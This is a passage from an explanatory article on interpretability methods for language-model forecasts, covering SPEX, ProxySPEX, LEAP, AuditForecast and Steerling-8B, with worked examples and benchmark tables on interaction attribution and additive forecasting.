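1. It runs the model on structured families of masked inputs. A short Fourier transform of one family's outputs gives, in the main experiments, 256 sums, each of which mixes a different group of coefficients. If few coefficients are large, many sums contain only one large coefficient. SPEX uses three random groupings, so two coefficients that share a sum in one grouping may separate in another.
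2. It works out which combination each large coefficient belongs to. To do this, it reruns each family with a chosen set of inputs switched from present to absent or the reverse. Switching A, for example, reverses the sign of the coefficients for A and AB but not the one for B. The pattern of reversals over many such sets identifies the combination. The sets come from an error-correcting code, so SPEX can still read the pattern when noise gets some signs wrong.
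3. It subtracts each coefficient it has found from the other sums that contain it. This may leave another large coefficient alone in its sum, so SPEX repeats the search until it finds nothing new.

The subset term for a combination S of k inputs is then (−2)^k times the sum of the coefficients of S and of every combination that contains it. For A and B, this gives 4 × (−0.3) = −1.2, as before.

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on DistilBERT with film reviews, and on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with two question-answering datasets, HotpotQA and DROP. HotpotQA requires facts from several Wikipedia articles, and DROP requires operations such as counting and adding. The inputs were words, or sentences for HotpotQA. The table shows R², the share of the variation in the model's output that each explanation predicted over 10,000 new random masks per text. The pair model is a regression with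 a term for every input and every pair of inputs. It was too slow for long texts.

| Task and length | Best additive fit | Pair model | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 32–63 words | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Film reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.59 | – | 0.71 |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| HotpotQA, 32–63 sentences | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.53 | – | 0.63 |
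| DROP, 32–63 words | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| DROP, 512–1,023 words | 0.48 | – | 0.55 |

Interactions matter in these tasks, and pairwise interactions account for much of the gain where the researchers could fit them. On long inputs, SPEX still fails to explain between about 30% and 50% of the variation. The test also removes about half of each text every time, so a good result is weak evidence of how well the method captures the effect of removing one or two sentences from an otherwise complete text, which is what most users of a forecast want to know.

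In one case study, Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, and asked whether it was true or false that "you should not pull the lever". The model wrongly answered false 92.1% of the time. They used SPEX to explain the log-probability of "True" minus that of "False", which has the same form as the log odds of a one-token forecast. SPEX found a negative effect for the combination of both occurrences of "trolley" with "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was answering the familiar version of the puzzle. They did not test this by rewording the question, but they did run a test on the small Llama model. There, SPEX gave negative effects to many words in the last sentence, a remark about not having stretched, and deleting that sentence raised accuracy from 11.8% to 20.8%.

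### Fewer runs with decision trees

SPEX needs tens of thousands of runs at the settings in the table. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduce this number in *ProxySPEX* by assuming that large interactions are hierarchical, meaning that when a combination of inputs has a large Fourier coefficient, its smaller parts usually do too. In samples of film reviews and captioned images, they took the combinations with the largest coefficients and removed one input at a time from each. More than 80% of the resulting smaller combinations also had coefficients among the largest.

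ProxySPEX runs the model on randomly masked inputs and trains boosted decision trees to predict the outputs. Boosted trees are a sequence of small trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. They suit hierarchical effects because a tree splits on one input first and then on others that matter given that split. ProxySPEX calculates the trees' Fourier coefficients exactly and keeps the largest ones; about 200 were enough in the tests. It then re-estimates their values from the original runs if this improves the predictions.

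The hierarchy assumption still allows an effect that requires both C and D, because the two articles have separate Fourier coefficients even though they have no separate effects in the subset expansion. It would exclude a forecast that rises when exactly one of two articles is present and returns to its baseline when both are, but news rarely has that effect. The trees did poorly in simulations with only five-way effects of this alternating kind.

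Butler and colleagues tested ProxySPEX on reviews and DROP passages of 256 to 512 words, HotpotQA contexts of 64 to 128 sentences, and captioned images with 60 to 85 patches and words. ProxySPEX fitted the model outputs about 15% to 25% better than LASSO, an additive baseline, and matched SPEX with about a tenth of the runs. The paper is inconsistent about the size of the Llama models used for question answering, giving 8 billion parameters in the main text and 3 billion in the appendix.

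These tests used between 2 and 8 times n log₂ n runs. The table compares this number with the number of runs for SPEX at the setting used above and for testing every combination.

| Inputs | Every combination | SPEX | ProxySPEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 16,128 | 70–270 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 21,504 | 170–690 |
| 100 | About 10³⁰ | 31,488 | 1,300–5,300 |
| 500 | About 10¹⁵⁰ | 39,168 | 9,000–36,000 |

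SPEX is not worth using at this setting for 14 or fewer articles, because running the model on every combination takes fewer runs and gives the exact answer. The ProxySPEX figures for 10 and 20 inputs come from applying the rule to prompts much shorter than those tested.

ProxySPEX reports the interactions in its trees, which may differ from those in the model. ProxySHAP, by Thies and colleagues, also fits trees, but then corrects for this difference by estimating the interactions in what the trees failed to predict. Over 54 datasets of tables, images, text and graphs, it had lower errors than ProxySPEX and KernelSHAP-IQ, an earlier regression method. The correction mostly helps with fewer than about 30 inputs. With more inputs, it can add more noise than it removes unless there are many runs.

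Zhang, Duan and Zhang (2026), in *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution*, use a surrogate that has no list of terms and predicts the output for a new combination from the outputs for similar combinations. They used it to measure the influence of training tasks and of examples in a prompt, and its scores had a 25% higher correlation with true leave-one-out effects than those of linear surrogates. It can capture interactions between pairs, but each fitted weight applies to a whole sampled combination, so a reader cannot tell from the weights which inputs interact.

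### Learned groups

Scoring a few groups of inputs produces a much shorter explanation than scoring every possible combination. Sum-of-Parts, the model that You and colleagues built in response to their bounds on the errors of single-input scores, learns the groups from data. A trained attention module selects up to 20 groups, each with a fifth of the input's tokens, and the groups can overlap. An existing model, whose weights stay fixed, makes a separate prediction from each group. A second trained module gives each group a weight c, and the output is

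c₁y₁ + c₂y₂ + … + cₘyₘ

where yᵢ is the prediction from group i. The contributions therefore sum exactly to the output, and a group of articles C and D can receive credit that neither article would get alone.

The explanation applies to a new model, Sum-of-Parts, which is less accurate than the original. On MultiRC, a set of questions about short passages, the error rate was 31.8% for BERT alone and 36.6% for Sum-of-Parts. On images, the error rate rose from 9.7% to 26.7%. Each prediction also takes up to 20 runs of the original model, although on images accuracy stopped improving after five groups.

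We also cannot use the sum to predict the effect of removing an article, because the groups and their weights depend on the whole input and may both change when an article is removed. The weights are never negative and sum to one, so the output is a weighted average of the groups' predictions. If we applied this to the four-article forecaster with A and B as one group and C and D as another, the predictions would be 0.2 and −0.2, and no weighted average of those could reach the true value of 1. A single group of A, C and D would reach it. The theorem that suitable groups can bring the errors to zero does not require the weights to be nonnegative and sum to one.

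### An ordering instead of a sum

Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, give up the sum altogether. Their method ranks internal components, such as attention heads or sparse autoencoder features, by how much they help to preserve a model's answer. At each training step it draws a number k at random and converts the scores s into weights between 0 and 1:

αᵢ = σ(sᵢ + cₖ)

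Here σ is the S-shaped logistic function, and cₖ is the value that makes the weights sum to k. Components with a weight near 1 keep their activations, while the others move towards the activations they have on a contrasting input. Gradient descent then adjusts the scores to preserve the original answer. Because k keeps changing, the same scores have to work for sets of every size, so the ten best components are always among the twenty best.

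The scores are neither complete nor linear. Adding 5 to all of them would leave every weight unchanged, so their total has no meaning. The impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues does not apply to them, because it covers only methods that are both complete and linear. But the scores do not measure how far a component moved a forecast, and converting them into percentages would be meaningless.

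An ordering can also hide interactions. If we ranked the four articles by how well they preserve a high forecast, the best single article would be A or B, and the best set of three would be one of these with C and D. The ideal order would start with A and end with its duplicate B, or the reverse. That order is sensible for choosing a short reading list but wrong for dividing credit. If C and D together added 1.5 instead of 0.8, the best single article would still be A or B, but the best pair would be C and D, so no ranking could have both the best article in first place and the best pair in the top two.

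On the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a public test of such rankings, the method scored 5.6 and the runner-up 1.95. The benchmark keeps only the highest-ranked components and measures how strongly the model still favours its original answer, with the complete network scoring 1. A score of 5.6 means that partial networks often favoured the answer much more strongly than the whole model did. The method is useful for finding components that support an answer, but these partial networks do not accurately reproduce the model's output. Arora and colleagues recognise this problem and add a measure that gives higher scores to small sets of components that preserve the answer. On that measure, their method either beat integrated gradients or came close, depending on the type of component.

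The method took 5,000 training steps per task in extended tests and produced one ranking of features for a whole dataset. It could therefore suggest which features matter for employment forecasts in general, but not which mattered for the forecast from a particular article.

### Reading the terms

Even an exact list of interactions is hard to summarise. The absolute sizes of the four effects in the example (1.2, 1.2, 1.2 and 0.8) add up to 4.4, so shares based on these sizes would be 27% each for A, B and their overlap, and 18% for the combination of C and D. The governor's statement would then get 82%, although it contributes 1.2 of the total change of 2, or 60%. Adding the three related terms with their signs before calculating the share gives the right figure, but requires knowing which terms belong together.

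The terms also depend on the starting point. If we start from the full prompt and describe what each removal does, the same forecaster has these effects: −0.8 for removing C, −0.8 for removing D, +0.8 for removing both, and −1.2 for removing both A and B. C and D then appear to overlap, while A and B appear to matter only together. Both lists give all 16 forecasts correctly. The method of removal also matters. SPEX and ProxySPEX replaced words with an unknown-word symbol, which can make the text unnatural.

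Sparsity has been observed in certain models and tasks, but no theorem guarantees it for a new forecaster. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) reports that the vast majority of interactions in the language models it examined were close to zero. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that SPEX can fail when interactions are not sparse. This can happen with ordinary news, since ten reprints of one story produce 1,023 non-zero terms in the subset expansion. If we start from the full prompt instead, the same reprints need only one term, for the removal of all ten. The number of terms also depends on the output scale. Five articles with independent effects on the log odds need five terms on that scale, but up to 31 for the probability.

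Labels do not make large combinations much easier to understand. Sanchez and Yu (2026) judge in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* that researchers still find complex logical combinations of words hard to interpret. Yu also worked on SPEX and ProxySPEX. Combinations of whole articles should be easier to interpret, since an economist can check a claim such as "the promise and the inflation figure matter together."

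### Trying them on forecasts from text

No published work appears to test any of these methods on forecasts made from news or other text. The closest application is to quantitative trading models. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* lists this application among the uses of interaction-based explanations, but does not describe the models as text-based.

For a forecaster that outputs a single token, the number of runs is manageable. With 20 articles, ProxySPEX would take 170 to 690 runs, compared with 232 for testing every article and every pair. A forecaster that writes out its reasoning might need ten generations per run to reduce the noise, or up to 6,900 generations in all. Removing articles at random, as ProxySPEX does, can also reveal duplication that removing pairs misses. If a story appears three times, random removal leaves out all three copies in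 one prompt out of eight. With ten copies this happens in only one prompt out of 1,024, so the analyst would do better to look for reprints by comparing the articles.

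## Can a forecaster be built so that its explanation adds up?

All the methods so far fit scores to a finished forecaster. Developers can instead build the forecaster as a sum. If a model rates each article on its own and a fixed formula adds up the ratings, one list of scores predicts the effect of every removal exactly. But the forecaster then can't use any information that depends on two articles together.

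### One model call for each piece of evidence

LEAP, short for Likelihood Elicitation and Aggregation for Probabilistic forecasting, follows this plan. Its developers, Chen and colleagues (a different team from the one behind the brain scan), start with a question and a fixed set of retrieved texts. LEAP then works in five steps:

1. It sets a prior, which is the forecast before any evidence. If the quantity has a numerical history, like a share price, LEAP computes the prior from that history. Otherwise it asks a language model for a base rate without showing it any evidence, or uses a neutral prior.
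2. It makes a separate model call for each item of evidence. The call sees the question and that item only, and it does not forecast. It labels how strongly the item supports or opposes each possible answer, and a fixed table turns the label into a likelihood. LEAP repeats the call and weakens the item's effect if the answers disagree.
3. It groups items that share a source, using a short key that each call returns, and keeps one item from each group.
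4. It combines the prior and the likelihoods with Bayes' rule, which takes arithmetic but no further model calls.
5. It repeats the arithmetic without each item in turn and reports the change as that item's contribution.

For a yes-or-no outcome, the simplest form of the combining step is

log odds of the forecast = log odds of the prior + log LR₁ + … + log LRₙ

Here LRᵢ, the likelihood ratio, is the probability of seeing item i if the answer is yes, divided by the probability of seeing it if the answer is no. A label of "strong support", for instance, typically becomes a ratio of 0.85/0.15, or 5.7, which adds 1.73 to the log odds. The formula is valid only if the items are independent given the answer, meaning that once we know the answer, seeing one item doesn't make another more or less likely.

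### When the contributions add up

Suppose the prior probability is 0.20, or odds of 0.25, and three items have likelihood ratios of 3, 2 and 0.5. Multiplying the prior odds by all three ratios gives odds of 0.75, or a probability of 0.43.

| Item | Likelihood ratio | Contribution in log odds | Leave-one-out change in probability | Shapley value in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | +1.10 | +0.2286 | +0.2238 |
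| 2 | 2 | +0.69 | +0.1558 | +0.1398 |
| 3 | 0.5 | −0.69 | −0.1714 | −0.1350 |
| Sum | | +1.10 | +0.2130 | +0.2286 |

In log odds, the contributions add up exactly to the forecast's change from −1.39 to −0.29, and leave-one-out scores, Shapley values and the effect of each item alone are all the same. In probability, they differ. The leave-one-out changes sum to 0.213, but the forecast moved by 0.229. Shapley values sum to the full 0.229, and they take almost no computation here because one line of arithmetic gives the forecast for any subset of the items.

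Most of the contributions that LEAP reports don't add up like this. Of the 347 questions in its benchmark, 266 have several options, exactly one of which is right. For these, LEAP reports the change in the probability of the leading option. It also discounts items that favour the same option by their rank among those items, so removing one item changes the weight of others. If two equally strong items would each add 1 to the log odds on their own, and the lower-ranked one counts half (a discount invented for this example), together they add 1.5. Removing either leaves 1, so each contributes 0.5, and their contributions sum to 1 rather than 1.5.

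For 29 questions where several options can be right at once, the log odds do add up. But the reported contribution is the total absolute change in the options' probabilities, which has no sign.

The other 52 questions have numerical answers. For these, LEAP averages the prior and the values that the items imply, giving more weight to the more certain ones. Each new item reduces the weight on the rest, as new text does in attention.

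Chen and colleagues publish one such forecast in detail, for the highest price of Apple's shares on 23 January 2026. The prior, based on seven recent daily highs, had a mean of $250.74. One item gave the previous day's high, also $250.74, and another gave a quoted price of $247.65. The forecast was $250.16, which is $0.58 below the prior mean. The quoted price contributed −$0.67. The previous high contributed +$0.15, even though it equalled the prior mean, because it diluted the effect of the lower quote. A third item contributed +$0.07 and the rest contributed almost nothing, so the contributions sum to −$0.45 rather than −$0.58.

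The previous high was presumably also one of the seven used to set the prior, so LEAP would have counted it twice. Without the second count, the forecast's standard deviation would have been $6.40 instead of $5.70. Grouping cannot prevent double counting of this kind, because it compares items only with one another, not with the prior. The actual high was $249.41, which is closer to the $249.00 that the same model gave when it read everything in one call than to LEAP's forecast, though one case is weak evidence about which method is better.

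### Does the sum forecast as well?

Chen and colleagues compared LEAP with a single call that gave the same model all the evidence together. The Brier score in the table is the average squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, so lower is better.

| Model | Accuracy, single call | Accuracy, LEAP | Brier score, single call | Brier score, LEAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 62.4% | 64.1% | 0.231 | 0.237 |
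| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 62.7% | 65.4% | 0.233 | 0.234 |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 59.3% | 61.0% | 0.264 | 0.252 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 64.7% | 68.7% | 0.274 | 0.210 |
| Grok-4.20-Fast | 63.1% | 71.3% | 0.297 | 0.192 |

LEAP was more accurate with every model, though the smallest gains amounted to about five questions. Its Brier score was clearly better with two models, slightly better with one and no better with the other two. When Chen and colleagues also applied it to evidence that four existing agent systems had collected, the average Brier score fell from 0.481 to 0.316.

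Only 157 of the questions are forecasts, taken from the FutureX benchmark. The other 190 come from GAIA and BrowseComp, two tests of finding facts online, and the researchers rewrote most of them as multiple-choice questions. LEAP's advantage does not depend on these 190, since in a subset of 60 questions it improved the Brier score on the FutureX forecasts from 0.284 to 0.214.

The researchers used the same subset, with GPT-5.4-mini, to find out where the improvement comes from.

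| Method | Tokens per question | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Single call | 5,733 | 0.269 |
| Single call, given LEAP's prior | 6,521 | 0.251 |
| Average of two such calls | 11,753 | 0.250 |
| LEAP without repeated calls | 5,869 | 0.222 |
| LEAP | 11,508 | 0.206 |

Extra computation does not explain the result, since LEAP without repeated calls used about as many tokens as the single call and still did much better. The prior matters a great deal, since without it LEAP scored 0.281, worse than the single call. Averaging probabilities instead of multiplying likelihoods gave a score of 0.239. These differences are rough because there were only 60 questions, but they don't suggest that an additive combining step reduces accuracy on questions of this kind.

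The single call's main fault was overconfidence. Its calibration error, the average gap between a method's confidence and how often it is right, was 0.184, compared with 0.088 for LEAP. Part of LEAP's advantage may therefore come from the moderate values in its table of likelihoods, and a single call with probabilities corrected for overconfidence would be harder to beat.

### Counting one report twice

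The independence assumption fails whenever two items repeat the same information. In the worked example, suppose a second outlet reprints item 1, which has a likelihood ratio of 3. If the forecaster treats the copy as new evidence, the forecast rises from 0.43 to 0.69. If it counts item 1 five times in all, the forecast reaches 0.98.

The explanation does not reveal this error. Each of two copies gets a contribution of 1.10, and removing either one would lower the forecast from 0.69 to 0.43, so the scores accurately describe the forecaster even though the forecaster is wrong.

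Grouping by source fixes the simple cases. In the 60-question subset, it reduced the average number of items from 5.1 to 4.4, and calibration error fell from 0.158 to 0.088. Chen and colleagues also tried grouping everything from the same website. This left an average of 3.7 items and gave a slightly lower calibration error of 0.080, but the Brier score rose from 0.206 to 0.214, probably because the broader grouping discarded some useful evidence.

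Grouping also changes what a contribution means. LEAP discards the copy before computing the scores and doesn't restore it when removing the original. The score of 1.10 is therefore the effect of losing the source, not one article.

The repair depends on the keys, but the calls that write them have no access to one another's items, so they can name the same event differently. LEAP ignores capitals, word order and common words, and merges two keys if the remaining words are identical. It would not merge "governor speech" with "central bank statement", even if both articles reported the same event. Partial overlap is even harder to handle. Two economists who base their forecasts on the same survey are separate sources, but their forecasts are not independent evidence.

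### Evidence that matters only in combination

No grouping rule of this kind can recover synergy. In the earlier four-article forecaster, A and B duplicate each other (1.2), and C and D matter only together (0.8). Suppose each isolated call returns the correct effect of its article alone.

| How the forecaster combines the articles | Log odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Reads all four together | +1.0 | 73% |
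| Adds separate judgments, no grouping | +1.4 | 80% |
| Adds separate judgments, A and B grouped | +0.2 | 55% |

Ignoring both problems happens to give a forecast closer to the right one, because the errors partly cancel. Once grouping removes the duplicate, nothing offsets the missing 0.8. If C and D had the same source key, LEAP would keep one and discard the other, which would not help either.

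One extension would be to ask the model about pairs as well. Adding the pair terms from the subset expansion, −1.2 for A and B and +0.8 for C and D, would restore the correct forecast. LEAP's main runs allowed at most six items per question, so this would take at most 15 more calls, not counting repeats. Copies would still have to be grouped first, because three copies of the governor's statement would otherwise contribute 3 × 1.2 − 3 × 1.2 = 0, as though no one had reported it.

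Even with pairs, the explanation would cover only the combining step. It could show that an article tripled the odds, but not why the model gave the article that much weight. In one call for the Apple forecast, the model misread an analyst's target price of $190 as an estimate of the next day's high. LEAP rejected the item because $190 was more than four standard deviations from the prior mean, but it applies this check only when the prior comes from data. A subtler misreading would have been included in the sum, and its contribution would have been precise and reproducible despite the error. A user could, however, apply the usual attribution methods to a single call, which is a much smaller task than explaining a forecast made from the whole prompt.

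### Letting one agent set all the multipliers

*From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (Cao, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses the same arithmetic without the isolation. In its system, AuditForecast, an agent first chooses a quantitative model, such as a model of share returns, and computes a base probability from it. The agent then searches for factors the model leaves out and gives each one an odds multiplier. The final odds are the base odds times all the multipliers, as in the worked example, so the contributions always add up in log odds.

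Before setting the multipliers, the agent checks whether any factors share an underlying cause, and revises, merges or discards those that do. Because it can see all the evidence, it could merge a conditional promise and the news that its condition has been met into one factor with a suitable multiplier. LEAP has no equivalent step. But an agent that sees all the evidence can also choose a probability first and then set multipliers that produce it. The multiplication would still be correct, but the factors would be a justification after the fact. An isolated call cannot do this, because it has no access to the other items.

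On 831 questions that resolved in April and May 2026, AuditForecast did better than an ordinary search agent. With GPT-5.4, its Brier score was 0.123 on questions from the prediction market Polymarket, against 0.134 for the search agent and 0.149 for the market's own prices. On Kalshi, another prediction market, the scores were 0.087, 0.103 and 0.106. With Gemini-3-Flash, on a different set of questions, AuditForecast did worse than the market on Kalshi, scoring 0.128 against 0.117.

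### Predicting returns from labelled features

An additive forecaster can also add up concepts instead of articles. In the brain-scan study, Chen and colleagues used their 7,278 labelled sparse autoencoder features to predict share returns from overnight Reuters alerts. They fitted a logistic regression, whose log odds are linear in the features:

log odds of a positive return = b + β₁z₁ + … + β₇₂₇₈z₇₂₇₈

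Here zⱼ is the activation of feature j for the alert and βⱼ is its fitted weight. They refitted the weights every year on the previous four years of data. Feature j contributes exactly βⱼzⱼ to an alert's log odds, with no remainder and no need for gradients.

The sum is exact for a single alert, but not for the trades. The researchers averaged the probabilities of all alerts about a firm on the same day, which gives a different result from averaging their log odds. For example, two alerts with log odds of +2 and −1 have average log odds of 0.50, but their average probability is 0.575, which corresponds to log odds of 0.30. The researchers then bought the firms in the top fifth of each day's ranking and bet against those in the bottom fifth, so each position also depended on the news about other firms.

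They compared the features with dense embeddings, the ordinary vectors from the model's final layer, using the same regression and trading rule for both. The Sharpe ratio is the average return divided by the volatility of returns.

| Inputs | Sharpe ratio, firms weighted equally | Sharpe ratio, firms weighted by size | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense embeddings | 3.67 | 1.55 | 50.90% |
| 50 labelled features | 3.84 | 1.71 | 51.14% |
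| All 7,278 labelled features | 5.22 | 1.99 | 51.45% |

Using labelled features therefore doesn't seem to reduce performance here, and may improve it. The reason is unclear, because the features come from layer 20 and the dense embeddings from the final layer. Running the regression on the dense vectors from layer 20 would be a fairer test. Unlike the result for all the features, the result for 50 features also has a small advantage from hindsight, because the researchers chose the 50 using weights averaged over all the training periods, including later ones.

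The dense forecaster is just as additive as the one built on features, since both use the same regression. The features add names for the terms, so the explanation is only as good as the labels. The explanation also starts from the activations, so it doesn't show how the nonlinear network turned the words of an alert into an activation of 5 for a feature labelled "leverage".

### Language models with built-in concepts

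A logistic regression replaces the language model's own answer with a new forecast. Madsen and colleagues instead built the sum into the language model itself. Just before the output of Steerling-8B, their 8-billion-parameter model, a concept module rewrites the internal vector h as

h = Σ kᵢKᵢ + Σ uⱼUⱼ + ε

The first sum covers 33,732 known concepts, which the model learned from labelled training text. The second covers 101,196 unknown concepts that it found for itself. Each concept has a fixed vector (K or U) and an activation (k or u), and ε is whatever the concepts fail to capture. Only a linear step remains between h and the logits. If W_P and W_N are the output vectors for the answers P and N, known concept i contributes exactly

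kᵢKᵢ · (W_P − W_N)

to the log odds of P against N. In the brain scan, by contrast, the features sit at layer 20 and many nonlinear layers follow, so their scores rely on gradients. Steerling-8B also uses at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts for each token, which keeps the list short enough to read.

Any vector can be written as the sum of some parts plus a remainder, so the size of the remainder matters. After instruction training, known and unknown concepts together made up 89% of the total, which is the sum of the absolute contributions of both kinds of concept and the remainder. But this figure counts unknown concepts as explained. Contributions of 1 from known concepts, 7.9 from unknown concepts and 1.1 from the remainder would also give 89%, even though the known concepts, which are the only ones with names, would supply just a tenth of the total.

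The forecast is also a sum only over the concepts, not over the input text, because the effects of two articles can still interact when the model computes the concepts. To score input words, Madsen and colleagues use integrated gradients, with the model's mask token as the baseline.

Steerling-8B averaged 51.6 on seven standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, none of which tested forecasting. Six open models of similar size, trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation, had averages from 48.2 to 67.3. Steerling-8B scored about 11% below their mean of 57.8. After instruction training, it averaged 33.6 on six tests, 26% below the mean of 45.4 for five comparable models.

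The models in these comparisons also differ in data, computation and design, so the comparisons don't isolate how much the concept module reduces performance. In smaller experiments, Madsen and colleagues trained models with and without the module over a thousandfold range of computation, and concluded that it reduces performance by a small, fixed amount regardless of scale. Making the explanation complete reduced performance more. When they removed the remainder ε from a model of roughly a billion parameters, so that concepts accounted for the whole output, accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a text, fell from about 36% to 31%, and they kept the remainder.
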